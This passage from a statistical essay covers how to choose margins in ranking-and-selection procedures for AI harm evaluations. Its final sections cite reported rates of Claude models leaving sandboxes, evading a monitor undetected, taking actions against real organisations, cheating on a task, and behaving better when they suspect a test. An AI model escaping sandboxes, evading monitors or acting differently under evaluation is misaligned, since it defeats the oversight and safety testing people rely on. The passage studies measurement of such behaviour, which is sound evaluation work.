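Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much this choice affects a ranking. They used existing results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and sampled 100 questions from each subject. Every model had answered each question under 100 variants of the prompt, which gives 570,000 answers per model. They then used pairwise tests to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each model's rank.

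When they treated every answer as a separate unit, the models were clearly ranked and their intervals did not overlap. They then averaged each model's answers within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the units. The average scores stayed the same, but the intervals now overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

Treating the prompt variants as the units gave a clear ranking again, because the models' relative performance varied less between prompts than between subjects. For example, one model was clearly the best in clinical knowledge, while almost all the models were equivalent in virology. Having more prompts than subjects did not explain the clear ranking, since the result was similar with only 57 randomly chosen prompts.

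These analyses apply to different populations. If the units are answers, the ranking applies only to the questions and prompts in the evaluation. If the units are subjects, it extends to new subjects of the same kind. If the units are prompts, it extends to new prompts on the same subjects.

In an indifference-zone guarantee, each true mean in the condition μₖ − μₖ₋₁ ≥ δ is an average over whatever the team samples at random. If the team draws each run's task at random, with replacement, from a fixed bank of tasks, the runs are independent and the proofs can apply. But the "best system" is then the configuration that is most harmful on average across that bank.

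The most harmful configuration on one bank of tasks may not be the most harmful on others. Suppose A leads B by an average of 5 points across all relevant tasks, but its lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20. In a randomly chosen bank of 25 tasks, the average lead has a standard deviation of 4 points, so B is ahead in about 11% of such banks. If the team has one of those banks, running the same tasks more often would only make it more certain of the wrong answer. With 100 tasks, B would be ahead in fewer than 1% of banks. Even with a large random sample of tasks, behaviour in tests may differ from behaviour in use.

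The choice of grader and prompt raises the same issue. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studies evaluations in which one language model grades another's output. Naive standard errors leave out the variation from changing the judge model or the wording of its prompt. In applications to safety and ideology, they were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, the coverage of the naive intervals fell as the sample grew, because more data narrowed the intervals without reducing the error from the choice of judge.

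If the team's judge is equally harsh towards all five configurations, its bias cancels when they are compared. But if it is more lenient towards B's style of answer than towards A's, grading more runs does not remove the bias. A team that uses a single judge with a single prompt can therefore guarantee only that it selects the most harmful configuration according to that judge.

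## How the size of the margin is chosen

The proofs hold for any margin the user fixes in advance, so they don't help in choosing one. Bechhofer's formula for the number of runs, n = 2h²σ²/δ², divides by the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. The table shows this for the safety team's five configurations, with σ = 20 and 95% confidence.

| Margin (points) | Runs per configuration | Total runs |
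|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 190 |
| 5 | 150 | 750 |
| 2.5 | 598 | 2,990 |
| 1 | about 3,730 | about 18,700 |

The square appears because quadrupling the number of runs only halves the standard error of the difference between two sample means. To keep the PCS at 95% in the slippage configuration, the margin has to equal about 2.16 of these standard errors, so halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The same is true of Rinott's second-stage formula, (hS/δ)².

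Because KN eliminates inferior configurations early, a smaller margin adds less sampling than the last possible round suggests. If the team halves the margin, that round moves from 289 to 1,155, but few comparisons last that long. A configuration 25 points behind the leader typically drops out around round 55 instead of round 26, and one 5 points behind around round 231 instead of round 96. For clearly inferior configurations, the number of rounds therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ.

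For a fixed number of runs, the margin also depends on the confidence level. The team's 150 runs per configuration give 90% confidence at a margin of 4.2 points, 95% at 5 points, and 99% at 6.4 points. A team limited to 150 runs per configuration could report several such pairs and let readers use the one that suits their purpose.

### Two meanings of the margin

According to Hong and colleagues, the margin is the smallest difference in means worth detecting. On this reading, it describes the user's preferences, so the team can set it before running anything. To do so, the team asks how much less harmful than the worst configuration its choice could be and still be worth following up.

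The margin can also be read as a guess about the size of the best system's lead. The guarantee of a correct selection applies only if the true lead is at least δ, so a user who wants to rely on it needs a δ no larger than the lead. Jacobovic and Zuk give both readings in a single passage. They introduce the margin as a known minimum difference between the best systems and the rest, then add that it can also represent the experimenter's level of indifference. Fan and Hong also define it as the smallest difference worth detecting, but call a margin appropriate when it is smaller than the true lead. They add that the lead can change during a study if new systems join the comparison, so even a good guess may become outdated.

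The shortfall a team would accept and the lead it expects can be very different. Suppose the team would accept any configuration within 5 points of the most harmful, but expects the leader to be 10 points ahead and sets δ at 10. It then runs each configuration only 38 times. If the other four are in fact 5 points behind A, the team selects A about 66% of the time. Otherwise it selects a configuration 5 points less harmful than A, which is the largest shortfall it was willing to accept.

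A cautious team makes the opposite mistake, which Eckman and Henderson object to. It sets the margin at 2.5 to be surer that the systems' means lie in the preference zone, although Bechhofer's procedure with a margin of 5 would already ensure a good selection. The smaller margin adds 2,240 runs to reduce a shortfall that the team has said it can accept.

This objection is strongest for procedures that guarantee good selection, where the margin is a tolerance and the user doesn't need to guess the lead. A KN user, who has no such guarantee, has more reason to worry about the true lead. Eckman and Henderson cite a 1986 argument by Parnes and Srinivasan that a guarantee limited to the preference zone is useful only if the user is almost certain that the lead is at least δ, or if large errors are improbable when it is not. Both conditions depend on beliefs about the systems, and a user who holds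 such beliefs might do better to state them as a prior distribution and use a Bayesian procedure. Margin-free procedures also avoid the guess, by sampling until the evidence is clear.

### Margins taken from the data

A team that cannot decide on a margin may be tempted to do some runs first and use the gap it observes. Suppose it compares only A and B, and A's true lead is 2.5 points. The team knows that σ is 20 and runs each configuration 20 times. It then uses the gap between the two averages as δ in Bechhofer's formula for two systems at 95% confidence to find the total number of runs.

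After 20 runs of each configuration, the gap between the averages has a standard error of 6.3 points, so the observed gap is mostly noise. It is larger than the true lead about 71% of the time. In about one case in eight it exceeds 10.4 points, and the formula then requires no further runs, even though B has the higher average in a sixth of these cases. Overall, the team selects A about 86% of the time. With a margin fixed at 2.5 points, it would have run each configuration 347 times and selected A 95% of the time.

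When the margin is set from the observed gap, chance affects both the margin and the selection. If noise exaggerates the gap, the margin is large and the sample is small, so the team stops early when its data are most misleading. Rinott's procedure avoids this problem because its sample sizes do not depend on the first-stage means.

Some procedures use the observed gap but keep the user's margin, δ, as a minimum. Chen, Chen and Kelton, in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation of Indifference-Zone-Selection Procedures*, describe one that follows Rinott's formula but replaces δ, for each system, with the larger of δ and that system's observed distance from the leader. This treats the first-stage means as if they were the true ones. In tests, the PCS was slightly lower than Rinott's and exceeded the target "in most cases", which is weaker than a guarantee. Their new procedure divides a fixed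 budget among the systems. If the user enters no margin, it uses the current gap between the top two systems and updates it at every step, which they note makes the margin a random variable. The random margin affects only how the procedure divides its budget, since a fixed-budget procedure guarantees no particular PCS.

In *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems*, de Bruin, Elderhorst and colleagues (2026) search for good schedules for electric buses and for jobs on parallel machines. They repeatedly change a schedule slightly and simulate the old and new versions to see which is better. One method they test is Yoon and Bekker's 2019 version of Rinott's procedure, which also uses the larger of δ and the observed gap, but recalculates the gap as simulations accumulate. De Bruin and colleagues write that Yoon and Bekker showed that the usual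 guarantee still holds, with far fewer simulations.

In the strict sense, however, the guarantee fails even for two systems with a known variance. If the true lead is exactly δ, taking the full sample gives an error probability of α, apart from rounding. Stopping early does harm when it keeps a wrong choice that further runs would have corrected, and it helps when it keeps a right choice that further runs would have overturned. Each harmful sequence of results has a helpful mirror image, but the harmful one is more probable because it would have ended with the better system ahead. Early stopping therefore raises the error probability above α. Yoon and Bekker's Bayesian approach may explain the difference, because a Bayesian probability that the selected system is best depends on the prior and the data but not on the stopping rule.

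De Bruin and colleagues also cap the number of simulations in each comparison, and they acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee. In the machine-scheduling tests, comparisons often reached the cap of 400 simulations, but preliminary experiments showed no significant loss in schedule quality. The search deliberately accepts some worse schedules to escape dead ends, so an occasional wrong comparison between two similar schedules probably does little harm. Tolerating such errors would be harder to justify in a study that makes a single selection and acts on it.

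Neuhof and Benjamini apply a margin after collecting the data, as part of the claim they test. For each pair of language models on MMLU, they test whether one model's accuracy exceeds the other's by more than 2 percentage points. When they treated every answer as a separate unit and used no margin, each model had its own rank. With the 2-point margin, the intervals for the ranks overlapped. A larger margin makes this kind of test more demanding because the data have to establish a larger difference, whereas in Bechhofer's planning formula a larger margin is less demanding.

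In their account, a user can either set the margin in advance from knowledge of the field or derive it from the scores. A user who derives it from the scores should either choose the margin with one part of the data and test with the rest, or split α, the permitted error, between the two steps. Neuhof and Benjamini split α in a related analysis, using 30% to first discard uninformative subjects and 70% for the final ranking.

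The safety team could split its sample, using the first 20 runs of A and B to choose δ, then setting them aside and starting Bechhofer's procedure with new runs. The 95% guarantee would then be valid for whatever margin resulted. But the margin would still exceed the true lead 71% of the time, and the size of the shortfall the team tolerated would depend on noise. Splitting the sample makes sense for estimating σ or the likely range of scores, but not for deciding which differences matter.

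### Balancing the cost of sampling against the loss

Chick and colleagues ask whether α should be the same when an observation costs $0.0001 as when it costs $100,000. They argue that many users want to minimize the expected cost of sampling plus the expected opportunity cost of selecting an inferior system, and need neither a fixed confidence level nor a fixed budget. Procedures with this aim are called economics-of-selection procedures. The idea goes back at least to Herman Chernoff's work of 1961. He found the indifference-zone approach to sequential testing "rather primitive" and thought that a proper formulation had to include the cost of a wrong decision.

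The simplest case has one unknown mean. The first system has an unknown mean θ, and its observations are normal with a known standard deviation σ and cost c each. The second has a known value, which we set at 0. The user takes n observations of the first system and selects it if their average is at least 0. A wrong selection costs |θ|, the difference between the two systems, and happens with probability Φ(−|θ|√n/σ). The expected total cost is therefore

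cn + |θ| Φ(−|θ|√n/σ).

The best n depends on θ, which the user does not know. Chick and colleagues therefore look for the n that minimizes the highest possible total cost.

For a given n, the expected loss is small when θ is near 0, because a mistake costs little, and small when θ is far from 0, because mistakes are rare. The worst case lies in between. Let z = |θ|√n/σ be the gap measured in standard errors. The expected loss is then

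(σ/√n) · zΦ(−z).

The product zΦ(−z) has a single peak, where its derivative Φ(−z) − zφ(z) is zero. This happens at z* ≈ 0.752. The probability of error there is Φ(−0.752), or about 22.6%, and the height of the peak is f* ≈ 0.170. These numbers are the same whatever n, σ and c are, so the highest possible total cost is

cn + σf*/√n.

The first term rises with n and the second falls. Setting the derivative, c − σf*/(2n^(3/2)), to zero gives

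n* = (σf*/(2c))^(2/3).

In their example, σ is 100,000 and an observation costs 1, in the same units as the systems' performance. The formula gives n* ≈ 416, so sampling costs about 416 and the expected loss at the worst gap is about 833. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is always twice the sampling cost at the optimum.

Suppose the safety team knows from long use that configuration B has a mean harm of 40 points, and wants to find out whether A is more harmful. It decides that avoiding a shortfall of one point is worth 1,000 runs, so it counts each run as a loss of 0.001 points. With σ = 20, n* is about 142. The error probability of 22.6% is well above the usual 5%, but it applies when the true gap is 1.3 points, where the expected loss is under 0.3 points. If the gap is 5 points, the team chooses wrongly about once in 700 studies.

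When σ doubles, Bechhofer's formula requires four times as many runs to maintain the same confidence, but the sample size n* here rises by only 59%. Each run now provides less information, so it is better to accept a somewhat larger loss. If avoiding a point of harm became eight times as valuable relative to a run, the team would do four times as many runs, about 570.

### What replaces δ and α

Neither δ nor α appears in the formula for n*. The two-stage version for several systems with unknown variances shows how they drop out. After a first stage of n₀ observations, it gives system i a total of

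Nᵢ = max{n₀, ⌈g²Sᵢ²⌉}

observations and selects the highest overall mean. This is Rinott's procedure with g in place of h/δ. In Rinott's formula, the confidence level and the margin affect the second stage only through that ratio, so one number can do the work of both. Chick and colleagues choose g to minimize an upper bound on the total cost.

A user may still add a margin, which excludes true gaps smaller than δ from the worst case. This often leaves the sample size unchanged, because when observations are expensive, the sample is small and the worst-case gap is already larger than δ. In the example with σ = 100,000, a margin of 2,000 affects the sample size only if an observation costs less than 0.16.

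The team can use the same formula to find what a conventional margin implies about the value of a run. To compare A with the known standard at 95% confidence, it needs 44 runs for a margin of 5 points and 174 for a margin of 2.5. Under the worst-case criterion, 44 runs are optimal if a point of harm is worth about 170 runs, and 174 are optimal if it is worth about 1,350. A team that halves its margin therefore acts as though harm mattered about eight times as much relative to its own effort. Few users choosing between 5 and 2.5 points would think of it that way, but they may find it easier to say how many runs a point of harm is worth than how large a difference is "worth detecting".

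To use the method, the team must express the cost of sampling and the loss from a poor selection in the same unit. Companies can use money for both. For medicine, Chick and colleagues mention the conversions between money and quality-adjusted life years that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses when it assesses new drugs. A medical team could also count patients, comparing the number who receive the inferior treatment during a trial with the number who would receive it afterwards if the trial led to the wrong choice. The formula also assumes that a shortfall of 10 points is ten times as bad as a shortfall of one. That may be reasonable for production costs, but not where harm above some level is catastrophic.

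The expected number of observations grows with σ², so if the variances are unknown and can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case total cost is infinite for every g. The user has to supply an upper limit for each variance or use first-stage estimates in place of the true variances. Using the estimates has no guarantee, but in simulations with five systems it performed almost as well as knowing the true variances.

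Those simulations also compared the new procedures with older ones at different sampling costs. Rinott's procedure, with a margin of 10,000 and 90% confidence, took the same number of observations whatever they cost, and did worse compared with the new procedures as sampling became more expensive. No procedure had the lowest total cost in every configuration. A fully sequential version, which stops when the estimated benefit of one more observation falls below its cost, stopped too early when the best system was also the noisiest. The benefit of one more observation may be small even when fifty more would change the decision.

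### Margins in medicine

Clinical trials follow the 1/δ² law with patients in place of runs, so a mistake about the margin can prolong a trial by years or needlessly expose people to an inferior treatment. To help researchers avoid such mistakes, Jonathan Cook and colleagues published DELTA² in 2018, a guide to choosing the target difference, which is the difference between treatments that a trial is designed to detect. DELTA² recommends a difference that is important to at least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients or doctors, and realistic given what researchers know about the treatment.

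These grounds correspond to the two meanings of the margin, but DELTA² treats them separately and suggests different evidence for each. Researchers can establish importance, for example, by comparing changes on a symptom scale with patients' reports of whether they feel better. Reviews of earlier trials help show what is realistic. If the smallest important difference is larger than any realistic one, lowering the target would only let the trial detect a benefit too small to be important. The same can happen in a selection study, but its user still has to choose a system and may then reasonably choose on cost or convenience.

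Non-inferiority trials use a margin to limit how much worse a new treatment may be than the standard one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described a two-step method for setting this margin in its 2016 guidance. The first step is to estimate M₁, the benefit over placebo that the standard drug can be relied on to have in the new trial. This is usually the end of a confidence interval from past trials that is closest to no benefit. The second step is to choose M₂, the largest loss of that benefit that is clinically acceptable. M₂ cannot exceed M₁ and is often half of it.

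For example, suppose past trials found that the standard drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients, with a 95% interval from 6 to 14. M₁ is then 6 and M₂ might be 3, so the new drug passes if its trial rules out 3 or more extra deaths per 100. Without the limit set by M₁, a drug no better than placebo could pass. This margin is based partly on data, but only from earlier trials, so chance results in the new trial cannot change it.

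One prominent pair of margins comes from the FDA's rules for diabetes drugs. In 2007 a combined analysis of 42 trials, most of them unpublished, linked the drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. In December 2008 the FDA told companies developing drugs for type 2 diabetes to show that the drugs did not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably. The risk ratio was the rate of events such as heart attacks and strokes on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to do a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

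The stricter limit required about five times as many events. If a drug has no effect on risk and the two groups are equal in size, a trial needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of meeting the limit of 1.8, and about 611 for the limit of 1.3. The number of events needed is inversely proportional to the square of the limit's distance from no effect on a logarithmic scale, which is 0.59 for 1.8 and 0.26 for 1.3. The two-step rule let a drug reach patients after the smaller trial while the company collected the remaining evidence.

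A ratio of 1.3 adds more cardiovascular events when patients' initial risk is higher. It means six extra events a year per 1,000 patients if their initial yearly risk is 2%, but one or two if it is 0.5%.

The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020. The large trials completed under it had found no increase in heart attacks or strokes. Several of the drugs had reduced cardiovascular events, although saxagliptin had increased hospital admissions for heart failure. New draft guidance dropped both limits and asked for broader safety data, including more patients with kidney disease or existing heart disease.

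## Setting the margin to find the most dangerous AI model

A factory manager who selects a layout slightly slower than the best one loses a little output. In a safety evaluation, the "best" system is the most harmful AI model, and the safety team looks for it to learn how bad the worst case is or to limit access to it. If the team misses a more harmful model than the one it selects, it underestimates the danger.

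The margin δ limits this underestimate. Under Bechhofer's or Rinott's procedure, the most harmful configuration's true mean is less than δ above the selected one's, with probability at least 1−α. Kim and Nelson credit Barry Nelson and David Goldsman with pointing this out in 2001 for Bechhofer's procedure. The proof for KN covers only the preference zone.

### Fitting the margin under a release limit

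Suppose the team now records only whether each run caused serious harm. Its company will release the model only if every configuration causes serious harm in fewer than 10% of test runs, and the selected configuration has a rate near 6%. That leaves 4 points of headroom, which has to cover two uncertainties. The selected configuration's true rate may be higher than the measured one by some error e, and an unselected configuration may be worse than the selected one by up to δ. The team can therefore release the model only if

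measured rate + e + δ ≤ 10%.

To be 95% confident of both parts together, the team can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the selection and 2.5% in the estimate. For five configurations, Bechhofer's constant h is then about 2.44. The team plans the selection using a standard deviation of 30 points for a single run, which corresponds to a rate of 10%. It then estimates the selected configuration's rate from new runs, which have a standard deviation of about 24 points at a rate of 6%. The table shows three ways to divide the headroom.

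| Margin δ (points) | Room for e (points) | Selection runs per configuration | New runs of the selected one | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1,190 | 2,170 | 8,120 |
| 2 | 2 | 2,680 | 540 | 13,940 |
| 1 | 3 | 10,700 | 240 | 53,700 |

A smaller δ requires more runs of all five configurations, but a smaller e requires more runs of only one, so it makes sense to give most of the headroom to δ. The division in the first row requires close to the fewest total runs.

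The team has to fix δ before it sees the rates, so in practice it works backwards from the limit. With δ at 3 points and e at 1, it will approve the release if the measured rate is at most 6%. A configuration with a true rate of 6% would fail about half the time, while one with a true rate of 5% would pass about 98% of the time. A developer that wants a reliable pass therefore needs a model with a true rate somewhat below 6%.

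A team that has the data on every configuration can get a lower ceiling without using δ. Suppose each configuration has had 1,190 runs and the highest measured rate is 6%. The Wilson method gives an upper 95% limit of about 7.2% for that rate, and this limit is a ceiling for all five configurations. The most harmful configuration's own upper limit would cover its true rate about 95% of the time, and that limit can't be higher than the one for the 6% rate, because every configuration had the same number of runs and none had a higher measured rate.

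The release rule needs δ when this shortcut is not available. For example, a developer might compare the five configurations and give only the selected one to an outside institute. The institute can measure that configuration's rate as precisely as it likes on the same test, but it must rely on the developer's δ for the other four.

### Three decisions with different margins

The team may also want to choose a configuration for further study or decide which model to restrict, but the δ and α used for the release decision aren't justified for either purpose.

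When the team is choosing a configuration for further study, a mistake is fairly minor, because the team spends its time on one slightly less harmful than the worst and can return to the others later. On the original harm scale, a margin of 10 points and 90% confidence require only 28 runs of each configuration. Chick and colleagues propose balancing the effort of more runs against the loss from a poor choice. This approach suits the decision well because both can be counted in hours of the team's work.

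An error in a release decision is harder to reverse. The headroom determines the largest possible δ, and α is the probability of approving the model based on a false ceiling. A company might reasonably want 99% confidence, even though that requires more runs.

A developer deciding whether to restrict a model can err by leaving a dangerous model open or by keeping a useful one from people who need it. The benefit of a restriction also depends on which model users switch to. Suppose that model A causes serious harm in 6% of runs and model B in 5%. If the developer restricts only A and all its users move to B, the harm rate in their runs falls by only 1 percentage point. The margin should then be the smallest reduction in the harm rate that would justify the inconvenience of a restriction. If the two models differ by less than that, it makes little sense to restrict one and leave the other open,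 and the developer has to ask whether both are too dangerous.

### From percentage points to incidents

A margin in percentage points is hard to judge until someone multiplies it by the amount of use. If the selected model's rate is 0.2 percentage points too low as an estimate of the worst case, and people use the model a million times, the underestimate amounts to

0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 incidents.

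The same calculation can set the margin. A team that would accept an underestimate of at most 100 incidents in a million uses needs a δ of 0.01 percentage points. If two models have harm rates around 3%, the team would need to run each about 16 million times to have 95% confidence at that margin.

However, this assumes that every use is as likely to go wrong as a test run. Evaluators usually design scenarios to provoke harmful behaviour, and ordinary users may rarely create such situations. If one use in a thousand resembles the test, a difference of 0.2 points in the test means two extra incidents per million uses instead of 2,000. The team that accepts 100 incidents could then set its margin at 10 points. The formula then requires only 16 runs per model, which is too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

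The required number of runs is proportional to 1/δ², so a thousandfold uncertainty about how often the situation arises makes the number of runs uncertain by a factor of a million. Before committing to the runs a small margin requires, a team should find out how common the situation is, perhaps from records of how people use earlier models.

### Three Claude models in a sandbox test

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. One of Anthropic's tests placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and recorded whether they used files or credentials from outside it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved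 Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the result as an improvement over earlier models, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the rates.

| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

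Suppose that an evaluator had wanted to select the worst of the three with a margin of 10 points and 95% confidence. For three systems, h is about 1.92. A rate of 39% gives a variance of 0.39 × 0.61, or about 0.238. If the evaluator uses that variance for all three models, Bechhofer's formula gives

n = 2 × 1.92² × 0.238 / 0.10² ≈ 175

independent scenarios for each model. An evaluator who knew nothing about the rates could use 0.25, the largest variance that a yes-or-no result can have, and would need 184. Either number is quite practical. The lead of nearly 36 points is far larger than the margin, so the procedure would almost certainly select Mythos 5.

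This says nothing about which of the other two is worse. They differ by 0.2 points, and to separate them at that margin with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need

n = 1.645² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.002² ≈ 42,000

independent scenarios for each. Giving both models the same scenarios would halve this to 21,000 if their results had a correlation of 0.5.

*Section 4a*, a web summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a broad behavioural audit of 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios. Even if all 2,300 sessions counted as independent runs, an evaluator who ran that many for each model would need a margin of about 0.85 percentage points to compare rates around 3%. If the true difference were 0.2 points, the measured rates would be in the right order only about 65% of the time.

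Some important results come from much smaller samples. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5, with its usual cyber safeguards disabled, took actions that affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. That is a rate of 21%, with a Wilson 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. A comparison with a second model that behaved similarly, also run 43 times, would support a margin of about 14 percentage points, and the result would apply only to that exercise.

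The ranking can also depend on which runs count. In another AISI test, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that in the sandbox with the weakest protection, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was 32% for a newer model code-named DERWENT and below 15% for earlier models. But the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Over all runs, its rate was 0.36 × 45%, or about 16%. A model that never refused and succeeded 32% of the time would look less dangerous than Mythos 5.2 if only attempts counted, but twice as dangerous if all runs did. No margin resolves this, so the evaluator first has to decide whether to measure danger by what a model can do once it tries or by how often harm results.

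### Absolute and relative margins for rare harms

Percentage-point margins stop being useful when harm is very rare. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. If all the models being compared have rates that low, a margin of 1 point makes any of them a good selection, including a model with no harmful behaviour.

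The evaluator could instead set the margin as a ratio and ask for a high probability of selecting the worse model whenever its rate is at least r times the other's. For rare events, the variance of a yes-or-no result is almost equal to its rate. If the less harmful model has rate p, the difference in rates is (r−1)p and the two variances add up to about (r+1)p. The number of runs of each model is then approximately

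n = z²(r+1) / ((r−1)²p),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Multiplying by the sum of the rates, (r+1)p, gives the expected number of harmful outcomes in both samples together:

z²((r+1)/(r−1))².

The rate p no longer appears, so for a given ratio the evaluator needs the same number of harmful outcomes however rare the harm is. Reaching that number takes longer when the harm is rarer.

| Ratio of the two rates | Harmful outcomes needed in total | Runs of each model if p = 1% | Runs of each model if p = 0.01% |
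|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 270 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 24 | 810 | 81,000 |
| 1.5 | 68 | 2,700 | 270,000 |
| 1.25 | 219 | 9,700 | 970,000 |

Even a very large search may find too few cases to compare models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all from exercises by the same evaluation partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Four incidents are too few to establish even a threefold difference between two models. An incident rate calculated over all 481 million transcripts would also be misleading, because most of them offered no opportunity for such an incident.

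Relative margins make planning easier, but they don't measure how much harm is at stake. Doubling a rate of 0.01% adds 100 incidents in a million uses and 100,000 in a billion, while doubling a rate of 3% adds 30,000 in a million. The FDA's risk ratios had the same problem with patients at different initial risk. For a decision about release, the team should set the margin in incidents and convert it to an absolute rate. A ratio is more useful in an early comparison, when nobody knows roughly how common the harm is.

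### Selecting one model, a group, or everything above a limit

Selecting a single system suits a team that can study only one configuration. A developer deciding on restrictions can restrict several, so a subset is usually better. In the sandbox test, Gupta's rule would keep only Mythos 5 if each model had been through 175 scenarios. Without Mythos 5, and with 2,300 independent runs of each of the other two models, the allowance would be about 0.85 points and the rule would keep both. This result is more informative than picking Opus 5.5 for a measured rate that happened to be 0.2 points higher. Chen and Zhang's design, which returns one system when the lead is clear and a group when it is not, would serve the same purpose but would need a larger sample.

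However, both kinds of selection only compare configurations with each other. The most dangerous of five harmless configurations may need no restriction, and the least dangerous of five very harmful ones may still need a strict one. Kim and Nelson list comparison with a standard as a separate class of problem, in which the user compares every system with a fixed value or an existing system. With probability at least 1−α, Nelson and Goldsman's 2001 procedures keep the standard if no alternative is better, and select the best alternative if it beats both the standard and the next-best alternative by at least δ.

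If the team set the standard at the danger limit of 10%, with δ at 4 points, the procedure would guarantee detection of a configuration only if its rate was at least 14%, and one at 12% could pass. The team should set the standard at 6% instead. The margin then runs from 6% to 10%, so the uncertainty leads to unnecessary alarms about configurations in that range rather than missed dangers above it.

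A simple version for the team's five configurations runs each one n times and blocks the release if any measured rate exceeds a cutoff c. Two conditions determine n and c:

- If the most harmful configuration has a rate of 10%, its measured rate should fall below c at most 5% of the time. This requires 10 − c ≥ 1.645 × 30/√n.
- If all five have a rate of 6%, the highest measured rate should exceed c at most 5% of the time. For five independent rates this requires c − 6 ≥ 2.32 × 23.7/√n.

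Adding the two conditions gives 4 ≥ 104.4/√n, so n is about 680 and the cutoff is about 8.1%. The test takes about 3,400 runs, compared with 8,120 for selecting the worst configuration with a 3-point margin and then measuring it. It takes fewer because it doesn't have to identify the worst configuration, which used most of the 8,120 runs.

For a release decision, then, using a fixed limit takes less testing and better answers the company's question. It also suits decisions about restrictions, because it can lead the company to restrict none of the models or all of them. Indifference-zone selection is still the right way to choose a configuration to study when the team cannot study them all.

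### When models behave differently under test

All these calculations concern the rate of harm in the test. If a model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in use, the measured rate will be too low, and more runs will reduce the random error without removing this bias.

Suppose that the test understates each model's rate of harm in use by some amount between 0 and B. Let s be the selected model and w the one that is most harmful in use. In the test, w's rate is less than s's plus δ, with probability at least 1−α. In use, w's rate may be up to B higher than in the test, while s's rate is at least as high as in the test. Therefore

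true harm of w < true harm of s + δ + B.

More runs can bring δ as close to zero as the team likes, but they don't change B, so the team can't claim a margin smaller than B for behaviour outside the test. If B is 5 points, reducing δ from 5 points to 1 takes 25 times as many runs and lowers the total margin only from 10 points to 6.

A bias shared equally by all the models cancels when they are compared with each other, but not when a model is compared with a release limit. In that case, δ, e and B must all fit within the headroom together. If the headroom is 4 points and the bias is 4 points or more, no sample size is large enough.

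Test awareness in current models is common enough to make this a serious problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this may not act differently, so the figure does not measure B.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the published results don't show the direction or size of the change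 in behaviour. The bias would be zero if awareness never turned a harmful choice into a harmless one, and could be as large as 43 points if it always did.

Changing the model's belief about the test gives a more direct estimate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice ran a task that tempts models to cheat by taking a shortcut, with and without an opening sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

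| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | With the sentence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 27 |

The biases differ by 23 points, so they would not cancel in a comparison. Fable 5.1 has the higher rate either way, but a third model with a 20% rate in both conditions would look less harmful than Fable 5.2 without the sentence and more harmful with it. A 10-point margin would mean little in such a comparison. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one very obvious trap, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test even without the sentence, in which case the effect of awareness is larger than 27 points.

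These figures come from another test, but they help in judging the sandbox result. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation. In the sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 was 35.9 points below Mythos 5. If test awareness lowered its rate by 23 points more than it lowered Mythos 5's, Mythos 5.2 would still be about 13 points less harmful. The ranking would reverse only if awareness accounted for more than the whole gap. Almost any bias could reverse the 0.2-point difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so it is not worth running 42,000 scenarios on it.

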